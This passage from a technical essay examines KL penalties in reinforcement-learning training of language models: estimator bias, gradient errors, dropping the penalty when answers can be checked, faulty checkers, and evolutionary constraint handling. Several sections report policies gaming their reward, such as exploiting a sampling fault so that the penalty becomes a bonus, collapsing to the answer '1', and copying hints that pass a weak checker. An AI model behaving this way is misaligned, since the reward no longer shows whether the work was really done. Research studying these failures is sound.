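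If reward models are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are not independent. In their example, the true value V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, but nearly all of the very highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large errors. Selecting for even higher scores therefore never pushes the typical V above 1.

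Over-optimization appears in experiments, but heavy tails have not clearly appeared, so dependent errors are the better-supported reason to distrust a KL penalty. Theoretical work has also found failures that don't require unlimited rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a true reward between −1 and 1. Aouad and colleagues summarize it as showing that an agent optimizing over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

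Limiting the learned reward to a fixed range rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks, where very large gains and losses occur. If the reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the program has no incentive to avoid larger ones.

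## Policies that exploit the way the KL penalty is computed

Training software can't calculate a language model's KL divergence exactly, whereas a program can calculate exactly how far a beam exceeds its stress limit. The divergence is an average over every answer the model could write, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of just ten tokens. The software therefore estimates the divergence from the answers it samples and trains the policy using that estimate. If the estimate or its gradient is wrong in a consistent direction, the policy can drift from the reference model without being penalized, or even be rewarded for drifting.

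### Three estimates of one divergence

For a sampled token or answer y, let r now stand for the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y) instead of a penalty weight. Three estimates of the KL divergence are common:

K1 = −log r

K2 = ½·(log r)²

K3 = r − log r − 1

K1 is the log ratio from the definition of the divergence. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) explained why he often used K2 instead, which is biased but less noisy. He also explained how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low, which leads to K3.

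In the two-word example from the first section, the reference policy gives each word a probability of 0.5, the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the true divergence is 0.37.

| Sampled word | Probability | r | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Rare word | 0.1 | 5 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average | | | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

One sample in ten gives a K1 of −1.61, although a KL divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that this estimator is very noisy and can give negative values. They cause no lasting error here because they average out over enough samples.

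K3 is never negative, since log r is at most r − 1. Its average is also correct, because r averages 1 over the policy's own samples. K3 is no less noisy than K1 in this example, but it is much less noisy when the two policies are close. If the trained policy's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, a single K1 sample would typically be off by 0.2 and a single K3 sample by 0.006.

### A penalty that becomes a bonus

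All of this assumes that the software samples from the same distribution whose probabilities it puts into the formula. The *Training FAQ* in Hugging Face's documentation for its TRL library describes what happens when generation settings, such as a minimum length or top-k sampling, break this assumption. A minimum length stops the software from choosing the token that ends an answer until the text is long enough, and top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most probable tokens.

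Suppose the reference policy gives the ending token a probability of 10%, and the trained policy raises this to 90% while keeping the other tokens in the same proportions to each other. Below the minimum length, the software can't choose the ending token, so it writes the same text as before. But each token it writes now has one ninth of its probability under the reference, so K1 is −2.2 each time. Over 20 tokens the estimate is −44, and with β = 0.1 the policy gains 4.4 points of reward. The true divergence at each of these positions is about +1.8.

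The policy gets a bonus by making the ending token more probable. Hugging Face describes the policy making that token very improbable, but by its own formula that would raise the KL estimate. With top-k sampling, the policy can spread probability over tokens that the software will never choose, so the tokens it does choose look less probable under the policy than under the reference.

Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a fault can be much easier than learning the intended task. It recommends sampling without a minimum length or a top-k or top-p cutoff, and reports that these settings usually avoid the problem. The PPO example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same settings. The FAQ is evidence that the library's developers knew of the fault, but it includes no experiment to show how often the fault spoiled a training run.

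Using K3 would remove the bonus, because K3 can't be negative, but in the example it would add a penalty of 5.8 per token for a change that has no effect on the text. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains that, in general, K3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution being scored, and that on other tokens it doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

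### The slope of an estimate

An estimate can have the right average and still train the policy badly, because policy gradient methods need to know how the divergence changes with the network's parameters. Changing the parameters has two effects. It changes the estimate k(y) for each answer, and it changes how often the policy gives that answer. The full gradient is therefore

∇E[k(y)] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y)·∇log π(y)]

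Some software, including InstructGPT's, subtracts the penalty from the reward. It then treats k(y) as a fixed score and computes only the second term. Other software adds the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, which is a placement GRPO made popular. Automatic differentiation then computes only the first term.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the gradient that results from differentiating each estimate in the loss. K1's gradient is zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. K2 gives exactly the right gradient, although its estimate of the divergence is biased. K3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π).

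*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradients for K1 and K3 in both places and tests them in training. The table combines the paper's results with the two-word example. The slope is the rate at which the penalty appears to rise as the log-odds of the common word increase, and its true value is 0.20. A positive slope pulls the policy back toward the reference.

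| Estimate and place | Slope in the example | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable, best test scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| K2 in the loss | 0.20 | Not tested |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable, lower test scores |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction in this example. The penalty is 2.39 for the rare word and 0.14 for the common one, so the policy learns to write the rare word even less often, although it already uses it less than the reference does. K3 for the rare word rises as the word becomes rarer, but the update doesn't account for this. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss gives the correct slope, −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20.

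Tang and Munos show that the effect of K3 in the loss is accidental. The term r − 1 is there only to reduce noise, and multiplying it by any number leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but scales the strength of the penalty by the same factor. At zero, the penalty disappears. In one small experiment where the only training goal was to reduce the divergence, the divergence rose when the number was set to zero, which leaves only K1.

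Reversing the divergence also changes the best policy, which now gives each answer y the probability β·π_ref(y)/(c − R(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers are equally likely under π_ref and have rewards of 1 and 0, this policy picks the better one 71% of the time at β = 1, close to the 73% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.1, it picks the better one 95% of the time, compared with 99.995% under the usual penalty.

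Another error arises in long answers because software often differentiates each token's penalty separately, which ignores the effect of early tokens on later ones. If an opening word leads to a passage where the policy has drifted far from the reference, the penalty should make that word less probable, but a token-by-token loss doesn't. The correct method weights each token by its own log ratio plus those of all later tokens.

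### What the wrong gradients did in training

Shah and colleagues trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. They rewarded correct final answers and tried KL weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every weight. The researchers suggest that bias and noise caused this. The two-word example raises a more specific possibility, that the penalty was pushing the policy away from the reference.

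Adding the K1 estimator of the KL divergence to the loss should have been equivalent to training with no penalty, because its gradient averages zero. In some runs it was, but in others it made training unstable, probably because the gradient still adds noise to each update.

K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gains averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% and 4%. For Qwen, using K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using it in the loss alone, which supports the researchers' view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimate.

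But these comparisons used the same β for each method, and the strength of the penalty can differ even when β is the same. In the two-word example, the penalty is twice as strong with K3 in the loss as with K1 in the reward. Lower values of β gave better results with both methods, so K1 may have done better partly because its penalty was weaker. A fairer test would tune β separately for each method or compare the methods at equal KL divergence.

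Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same problems and compared the rewards reached at a given KL divergence. K3 in the loss reached about the same reward as the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered. K1 in the loss was the least efficient at every penalty weight.

The difference was large when the policies were far apart. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using only the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, and did so faster when it accounted for later tokens. Using K3 in the loss reduced the divergence only slightly.

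K3 in the loss is still a common choice. The configuration guide for verl, a training library that Shah and colleagues used, recommends it for GRPO with a weight of 0.001. Tang and Munos call this use of K3 a bug, which seems too strong for short runs that stay near the reference, where it works about as well as the intended penalty. But a developer who chose β using the usual closed form would get a different policy than expected.

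### Changing only the final answer

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, describe a failure that can occur even if the software computes the divergence correctly. They train a model on mathematics problems without using known answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a solution earns one point if its final answer matches the most common one and another if it has the right format. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards, with K3 in the loss and β = 0.005.

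They argue that the KL penalty leads the policy to change the final answer and leave the reasoning alone. K3 is never negative at any token, so a policy that changes only the answer is penalized at a few tokens instead of the hundreds it would take to change the reasoning. The vote is based only on the answer, so the policy still receives the full reward.

This argument only counts the places where a penalty can arise, so it doesn't prove that changing the answer alone gives the smallest penalty. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's solutions contain reasoning that leads to the answer "1", and after any other reasoning it writes "1" with a probability of one in a million. A policy that keeps the same reasoning but always writes "1" has a KL divergence of about 13.5 from the reference policy. A policy that produces only the reasoning that leads to "1" has a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9,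 so changing the reasoning gives a smaller penalty here. The argument misses this case because it compares changing only the answer with replacing all the reasoning, and leaves out changes that make some existing lines of reasoning more common.

At β = 0.005, however, the two policies lose only 0.07 and 0.02 points, while agreement earns a reward of up to 1. The penalty is too small to prevent either change, so something else probably determines which one occurs in training. The network can learn to repeat the same short answer for every problem, but the reasoning that leads to "1" is different each time.

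The rest of the proof shows that, if we ignore the KL term, the vote makes the group's most common answer more probable with each update, whether or not it is correct. In Ye and colleagues' simplified model, each answer has a parameter shared across all problems, so the answer becomes more probable on every problem. Once all eight solutions agree, they get the same reward and the vote no longer changes the policy. Ye and colleagues conclude that this state is stable if the KL penalty doesn't dominate the reward, but they don't calculate how large β would have to be to prevent it.

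Sampling can weaken the penalty further. If the policy writes "1" in all but one of 10,000 answers, nearly all of K3's pull back toward the reference comes from the exceptions. Ye and colleagues used 1,024 answers per update, so about nine in ten updates would contain no exceptions.

The researchers observed this collapse when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting, and the model came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer is 1. In one example, a model correctly derived that two numbers add up to −5/3 and then gave 1 as its final answer.

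The KL divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. The overall divergence stayed low, so a developer who watched only that figure could have missed the change.

Ye and colleagues then removed the answer tokens from the update, so that the vote could change only the reasoning. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 53.0% to 63.7% and remained stable. Training was still stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of their usual reward gradient, but it slowly got worse at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. This is good evidence that direct reinforcement of the answer tokens drives the collapse, but weaker evidence for the argument about the KL penalty, because the runs did not compare different values of β.

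### Cheap penalties and faulty ones

These cases can be sorted by what a larger penalty weight would do. On Michalewicz's test case 2, the software calculated the penalty correctly, but the infeasible solution's objective value outweighed it, so a large enough weight would have changed the ranking. The same is true of the answer-only collapse. At β = 1, even the less penalized route to "1" would incur a penalty of 3.9 points, while the reward can rise by at most 1.

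However, that weight would also block useful learning, because raising the probability of a correct answer from 2% to 100% incurs the same KL penalty as doing so for a wrong one. In test case 2, by contrast, the violations were always faults. The collapse is harmful because the vote rewards a wrong answer, so the policy is also exploiting a poor measure of quality, as in the reward-model failures of the previous section.

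The minimum-length fault is a measurement error that a policy can exploit. It resembles the error in the program that rounds a metal part's thickness before checking it, but it is worse. A negative divergence estimate turns the KL penalty into a bonus, and doubling β doubles that bonus. An evolutionary algorithm would exploit the fault too, since a policy with a negative estimate would score higher than one without.

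The gradient errors are different because the policy gains nothing from them. With K1 in the loss, a larger β only adds noise. With K3 in the reward, a larger β can push the policy further from the reference. An evolutionary algorithm would avoid both problems because it would compare whole policies by their average K1 or K3, and with enough samples either average would rank them correctly by KL divergence.

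## Dropping the KL term when answers can be checked

Removing the KL term avoids the search for a weight and the errors in estimating the divergence. Some developers remove it when they train with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. One of the three purposes that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty was to keep the policy from drifting away from text on which the reward model is reliable. That purpose doesn't apply when a program replaces the reward model.

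*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that training from human feedback should align a model without taking it far from where it started, but a model that learns long reasoning can diverge a great deal, so "this restriction is not necessary". The paper's system uses GRPO with several changes and no KL term. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to score 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, up from almost zero.

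Long answers make the KL penalty more of an obstacle, although the fact that a policy drifts is not in itself a reason to let it. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.05 per token and an answer has 5,000 tokens, for a total of 250. At InstructGPT's weight of β = 0.02, the penalty subtracts 5 points. In the ByteDance system, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, a difference of only 2 points. At β = 0.001, the penalty would subtract 0.25 points.

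The developers chose a rule-based reward because reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing the task better. They don't list this as a reason to drop the KL term, but it strengthens the case for dropping it. To make the rule easier to apply, they had a language model rewrite questions whose answers had the form (a + √b)/c so that they asked for a + b + c, and the checker only had to compare whole numbers.

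### Five changes and no test of the KL term

The paper's results provide little evidence about the KL term. Ordinary GRPO brought the model to 30% on the AIME. The developers then added five changes one after another, and the score rose to 36%, 38%, 41%, 42% and 50%. Removing the KL term was not one of the five changes, so its effect on the score could be positive, negative or zero.

One of the changes was meant to keep answers varied, which a KL penalty can also help to do. In early runs, the answers to some questions became nearly identical. The developers blamed PPO's clipping. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. They raised the limit on increases to 28% and kept the limit on decreases at 20%. The system still limits each update, but it does not penalize total drift.

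Another change penalizes long answers. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 point at 20,480 tokens, where the software cuts the answer off. Within that limit, a correct answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1, so a short wrong answer can't beat a long correct one. A penalty weight that preserves this order is easy to choose because the reward for correctness has only two values.

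### Removal and small weights on other tasks

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, however, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a KL term, and that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. The reward came from rules that checked the answer's accuracy and, in some runs, its format.

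The evidence is one plot of the format reward at the two weights. The researchers suggest the effect may be specific to this kind of task. Their best small model used a prompt with no format reward, so the plot doesn't show whether that model needed the penalty too.

It is surprising that such a small weight matters, since a KL divergence of 100 would add a penalty of only 0.01 points. Their use of K3 in the loss may explain this, though they did not test it. K3's pull on a sampled token grows in proportion to how much less probable the token is under the policy than under the reference. If the policy samples a token that it has made 10,000 times less probable, the pull at β = 0.0001 is about as strong as that of a typical reward. The penalty would then hardly limit ordinary drift but would make it difficult for the policy to reduce a token's probability to nearly zero.

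Liao and colleagues also found that policies can exploit rules. One prompt asked for a description of the video and then the answer, each in tags, but some outputs had an acceptable format without the description. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs included extra tags that contributed nothing to the reasoning.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer comparison because it left out the KL term and varied the reward. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. When the reward came from running the code against tests, GRPO stayed stable. After 100 steps, answers averaged about 5,300 tokens and accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark was 15.4%. The other four rewards measured only the model's confidence in its own text. They produced early gains, but by step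 100 answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049.

Leaving out the KL term was therefore not enough to cause a collapse in these runs. This supports the ByteDance developers' decision better than their own results do, although the evidence covers only about 100 steps.

Jin and colleagues then trained with each confidence reward again at β = 0.005:

| What the reward measures | Final accuracy, β = 0 | Final accuracy, β = 0.005 |
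|---|---|---|
| How far the token probabilities are from uniform | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| How low the entropy (uncertainty) of the next token is | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| The average log-probability of the tokens written | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| The gap between the two most probable tokens | 13.3% | 14.1% |

The first row exaggerates the benefit because it compares step 200 without the penalty to step 80 with it. The penalty slowed the collapse, but answers in the penalized run had already fallen to about 1,460 tokens by step 80. With the other three rewards, answers ended close to the 8,192-token limit without the penalty and at 1,000 to 1,200 tokens with it. Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty changed the form of the collapse. But answers in the unpenalized runs were also down to about 1,000 tokens at step 100, so part of the difference may depend on when each run stopped. Every penalized run ended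 below its peak of 15% to 16%.

A larger KL weight can also preserve reasoning that doesn't help. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model based on the log-probability it gave to a reference answer after writing its own reasoning. On long mathematical proofs, which their software could not check, the reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens. A larger KL weight prevented the shortening but made performance worse. They found that shorter reasoning already went with a higher log-probability before training, which may explain why training shortened it.

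In their main experiments, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001 on problems with checkable answers and no KL term on the long answers. One would expect the opposite from the argument for dropping the term on checkable tasks. In the 2026 experiments on mathematics and code, the usual weight ranges from zero (Jin and colleagues) to 0.005 (Ye and colleagues).

### The limit of a vanishing weight

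*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows why a tiny β may not give nearly the same result as β = 0 when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a question has five possible answers and the first three are correct. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The closed-form optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling, so the correct answers stay in the ratio 10:22:18 at any β. As β shrinks toward zero, the probabilities of the wrong answers approach zero and those of the correct answers approach 20%, 44% and 36%. This limit is the reference model restricted to correct answers, which the paper calls the filtered model. One could sample from it by rejection, as with Korbak and colleagues' chatbot that must never curse.

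At β = 0, however, every policy that gives only correct answers gets the maximum reward of 1. A policy that always gives the first answer scores the same as the filtered model, even though its KL divergence from the reference is 2.30 and the filtered model's is 0.69. At β = 0.001, that difference makes it score 0.0016 points lower, which is enough to make the filtered model the better policy. At β = 0, the divergence does not affect the score, so the choice among correct answers depends on how training happens to proceed.

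A very small KL penalty thus works as a tie-breaker. As in Deb's rules, the second criterion matters only among candidates that are equal on the first. The objective can also be read with correctness as the constraint and KL as the quantity to minimize, as in Moskovitz and colleagues' method. The penalty weight on errors is then 1/β, so lowering β raises that weight.

A "correct answer" here is a whole solution, so a mathematics problem with one right number can have many correct answers. The choice among them matters little to someone who takes a single answer, but it matters when a program draws many attempts and needs at least one to succeed. The paper cites growing evidence that training with verifiable rewards improves a model's single attempts but reduces the share of problems it solves when allowed many attempts, sometimes below the original model's share.

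The filtered model also casts some doubt on the claim that long reasoning requires a large departure from the reference. Its KL divergence is log(1/A), where A is the reference policy's probability of a correct answer. That is 4.6 if the reference is right 1% of the time and 13.8 if it is right once in a million attempts, both far below the 250 in the earlier example. A policy can become correct with little drift if the reference already produces some correct solutions. Larger drift must come from other changes, such as longer answers, a different style or a narrower choice of solutions.

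With larger weights, β controls how often the best policy is correct, but the relation depends on the reference. To reach a share μ of correct answers, the weight has to be

β = 1/(log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A))

For μ = 90%, β is 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference is right 90% of the time, no finite β gives exactly 90%, because any reward raises the share further. The same formula applies to individual problems. At β = 0.23, the best policy is right 90% of the time on a problem the reference gets right 10% of the time, but only about 45% of the time on one the reference gets right 1% of the time. The paper describes the target share μ as easier to interpret than β, but using it requires an estimate of A.

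The tie-breaker works only if the network can come close to the filtered model. Otherwise, at a small β, training favors a policy that is correct slightly more often over one that is much more varied. The paper demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine sequences are correct. The policy's choice of last symbol can depend only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model gives about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on 000 alone.

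This is a toy example, and the paper predicts, but does not prove, that the result extends to large models. Still, it shows that a small positive β does not guarantee variety. A tiny model collapsed when training began at a small β, even though it could represent the filtered model. Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. The outcome therefore depends on the schedule for β, and the remedy resembles Michalewicz and Attia's cooling schedule.

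The paper also suggests minimizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the filtered model to the policy. This divergence becomes large when the policy gives very little probability to a correct answer, so minimizing it favors variety. But this requires samples from the filtered model, which are rare on hard problems.

### Faulty checkers

A checker can be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, such as code that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. The wrong answers it accepts earn the same reward as the correct ones.

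Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time, and an answer that the checker rejects 85% of the time. In the closed-form solution, the policy keeps the 2:1 ratio of correct answers to accepted errors at every positive β, so its accuracy approaches 67% as β approaches zero. If β is zero, a policy that gives only accepted errors also earns the full reward. The KL penalty therefore offers some protection against accepted errors, but only because the reference policy gives correct answers more often.

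If the reference instead gives correct answers 2% of the time and accepted errors 20% of the time, always answering correctly requires a KL divergence of at least 3.9, while always giving accepted errors requires at least 1.6. A limit on the divergence restricts how far the policy moves from the reference, but doesn't determine whether it moves toward correct answers or accepted errors.

Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only the training record (the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts and the network itself) can guarantee that accepted errors become rarer without correct answers becoming rarer too. If the correct answers and the accepted errors traded places, the checker would give the same verdicts and training would proceed identically, so any update that reduces accepted errors in one case would reduce correct answers in the other. The result covers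 regularization, including a KL penalty, because regularization also relies only on the policy and the checker. It rules out a guarantee that holds in every case, but a penalty can still help in particular cases.

They demonstrated the problem by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to the test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

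The starting policy affects how serious this becomes. In a simpler simulated task, correctness improved along with the reward when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. In a neural-network version, a regularizer that acts on gradients instead of KL divergence did not stop accepted errors from becoming more common.

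Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to see whether they are really correct. The software then lowers the probability of the errors found, leaving out the part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate. If errors become rarer without affecting the acceptance rate, correct answers must replace them. On the digit task, the model reached 97.2% correctness when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. In many real tasks, an audit would require a person or a better checker, so the method needs fewer labels but still depends on a more reliable measure of correctness.

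### Moving the reference policy

Another option is to keep the KL term but replace the reference policy from time to time with a copy of the current policy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and ProRL, a method for long training runs, used such resets in 2025. Immediately after a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero.

This can help because in GRPO, once all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, their equal rewards no longer change the policy, but a KL term in the loss still pulls it back toward the reference. As the policy learns to answer more prompts correctly, more of them contribute only this pull. Resetting the reference removes the pull until the policy has moved again.

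If training reaches the optimum at every stage, resetting the reference policy has the same effect as lowering the weight. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, the best policy at β = 1 gives the better answer 73% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next stage raises the share to 88%, the same as a single run at β = 0.5. Each stage multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/β), so k stages at weight β end at the same policy as one stage at β/k.

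The equivalence fails if training doesn't reach the optimum. Suppose training has shifted the three correct answers in the example from a ratio of 10:22:18 to 1:48:1. With a lower β and the original reference, the penalty still pulls the policy back toward 10:22:18, but less strongly. After a reset, the penalty keeps the policy near 1:48:1 and increases if the policy recovers the two neglected answers. Similarly, if the policy has come to produce more accepted errors than correct answers, a reset makes that mixture the new reference.

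Changing the penalty weight in an evolutionary algorithm, on either a growing or a cooling schedule, never has this effect, because the constraints don't move. For example, with a squared penalty and a weight of 1, the metal part ends up at 0.5 instead of the legal minimum of 1. A reset would make 0.5 the new legal minimum, and the best thickness would then be zero. With a weight of 50, each reset would make the part 0.01 thinner.

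Resetting the reference policy is more reasonable for a language model because the reference is a starting point rather than a requirement, and a developer may want the policy to improve on it. But if the penalty is meant to preserve the original model's variety or abilities, resets can gradually lose them. Like Pixelis's slow-moving reference, resets put no limit on total drift.

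## Evolutionary techniques applied directly to policies

Constrained reinforcement learning and KL-regularized training use several techniques that resemble evolutionary ones, such as penalty weights that rise over time or double after a violation. Reference lists provide some evidence on whether researchers borrowed them. "Constrained Policy Optimization" (Achiam et al., 2017) cites no evolutionary work on constraints. Its older sources include Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes and, for the multiplier update, lecture notes on subgradient methods by Boyd, Xiao and Mutapcic (2003).

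Tessler and colleagues cite no such work either. They cite Altman's book, Bertsekas's textbook *Nonlinear Programming* (1999) and Borkar's 2005 paper on multipliers in reinforcement learning. They also cite a 2018 paper on random search by Mania, Guy and Recht, so they knew of at least one way to train policies without gradients. Stooke and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues took their terms from control engineering instead.

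A missing citation is evidence, but not proof, that researchers rediscovered an idea independently, since people also pick up ideas from courses, colleagues and software. Researchers most likely got penalties and multipliers from a shared source, mathematical programming, which is the subject of Bertsekas's textbook.

Even an explicit citation can fail to show where an idea came from. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) credits the weighted penalty on reward to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. That paper is about changes to the reward that leave the best policy the same, whereas a constraint penalty is supposed to change it. Xin Yao, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had invented stochastic ranking with Runarsson, so unfamiliarity with evolutionary penalties can't explain the choice.

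### A population of robot controllers

The same work is the clearest case of direct transfer because it applies stochastic ranking to neural-network policies. Its method, evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL), extends a 2018 method by Khadka and Tumer that trains policies by evolution and by gradients at the same time. A population of policy networks, called actors, controls the robot, and the software stores every step. An evolutionary algorithm selects the actors with the most reward and varies them by mutation and crossover. A separate policy, the learner, trains by gradients on the stored steps, and a copy of it occasionally replaces the worst actor.

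The researchers first tried only subtracting a penalty from the learner's reward. But evolution still selected actors by reward alone, so most of the stored steps came from actors that ignored the constraint. With penalty weights of 1, 10 and 100, constraint violation on the HalfCheetah robot fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the reward increased.

ECRL therefore brings the constraint into both halves of the training. Each generation goes as follows:

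1. Each actor controls the robot for one run, and the software records its total reward and average cost.
2. Stochastic ranking orders the actors by reward and by the squared excess of cost over the limit.
3. Crossover and mutation change all but the top few actors.
4. The learner trains on stored steps with the reward R − λ·C, where λ is the multiplier of the policy that produced the step.
5. Dual ascent updates the learner's multiplier, and the learner replaces the lowest-ranked actor. The software updates that actor's multiplier with the average excess cost of 32 earlier runs, which is steadier than the result of a single run.

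Ranking policies is less certain than ranking beams because the software evaluates each actor on only one run. For example, an actor with a true average cost of 0.38 will appear to exceed a limit of 0.4 about a third of the time if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers don't report the population size or P_f, the probability of comparing by reward alone, although Runarsson and Yao's results were sensitive to P_f.

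### Torque limits on five robots

The experiments used five of the robots from Tessler and colleagues' study (Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer) with a limit of 0.4 on average torque. The researchers tested the version in which evolution ignores the constraint, using eight fixed weights at powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100, which filled the large gap in Tessler and colleagues' weights. Weights up to 0.1 often led to more reward and more violation, and weights of 1 and above usually led to less of both. Scores were about 4,000 on Ant and 7,500 on HalfCheetah with the two smallest weights, and 200 on Swimmer with a weight of 0.1. These runs provide little evidence about penalties in ordinary policy gradient training, because the evolutionary half still selected for reward alone at every weight.

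The researchers then compared ECRL with several alternatives, including Tessler and colleagues' adaptive multiplier and IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier, a form of interior penalty. Only ECRL met the torque limit on Hopper and Swimmer. No method met it on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, though ECRL had the smallest violation. Every method met the limit on Ant, even the one with no penalty, so that task doesn't test constraint handling.

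The adaptive multiplier may have been a weak baseline in the 2023 comparison. In Tessler and colleagues' own experiments, it brought torque to 24% on Swimmer and 26% on Hopper, against a limit of 25%. The comparison started the multiplier at 0.001 and used a step size of 0.00001. A HalfCheetah run normally lasts 1,000 steps, so a million steps of training contain about 1,000 runs. The excess torque can't be above 0.6 on this scale. If the software updates the multiplier once per run, the multiplier can rise by at most 0.006 during training, so the method is close to a small fixed weight.

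The same arithmetic applies to ECRL's multipliers. The actors' multipliers start at random values between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and on HalfCheetah they would hardly move from their starting values. The sweep of fixed weights tested nothing between 0.1 and 1, so part of ECRL's advantage could come from using weights in that range.

The researchers addressed part of this with an ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. They tested stochastic ranking alone, ranking with a fixed weight of 0.001, and multipliers without ranking. The full method had the lowest violation on four of the five robots and was the only version to satisfy the limit on Hopper and Swimmer. Multipliers without ranking did worse although they started from the same range of random values, so the ranking evidently helped. It is less clear whether adjusting the multipliers helped,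 because the researchers did not test ranking with a fixed weight near 0.5.

The ranking also keeps a reward-seeking population from filling the stored data with steps that break the limit. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, where a single policy collects its own data.

### Vehicle scheduling without a multiplier

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, removed the gradient-trained learner and the multipliers. Their policy assigns transport jobs to automated vehicles in a factory. The goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible while keeping their average delay below 50. The policy gets its score only after the last job, so it is hard to identify good decisions with ordinary reinforcement learning.

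In each generation the software makes 256 copies of one policy, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and runs each copy on one of eight training problems. It ranks the copies by stochastic ranking and updates the original policy:

new θ = θ + (α/(N·σ))·Σ f_i·ε_i

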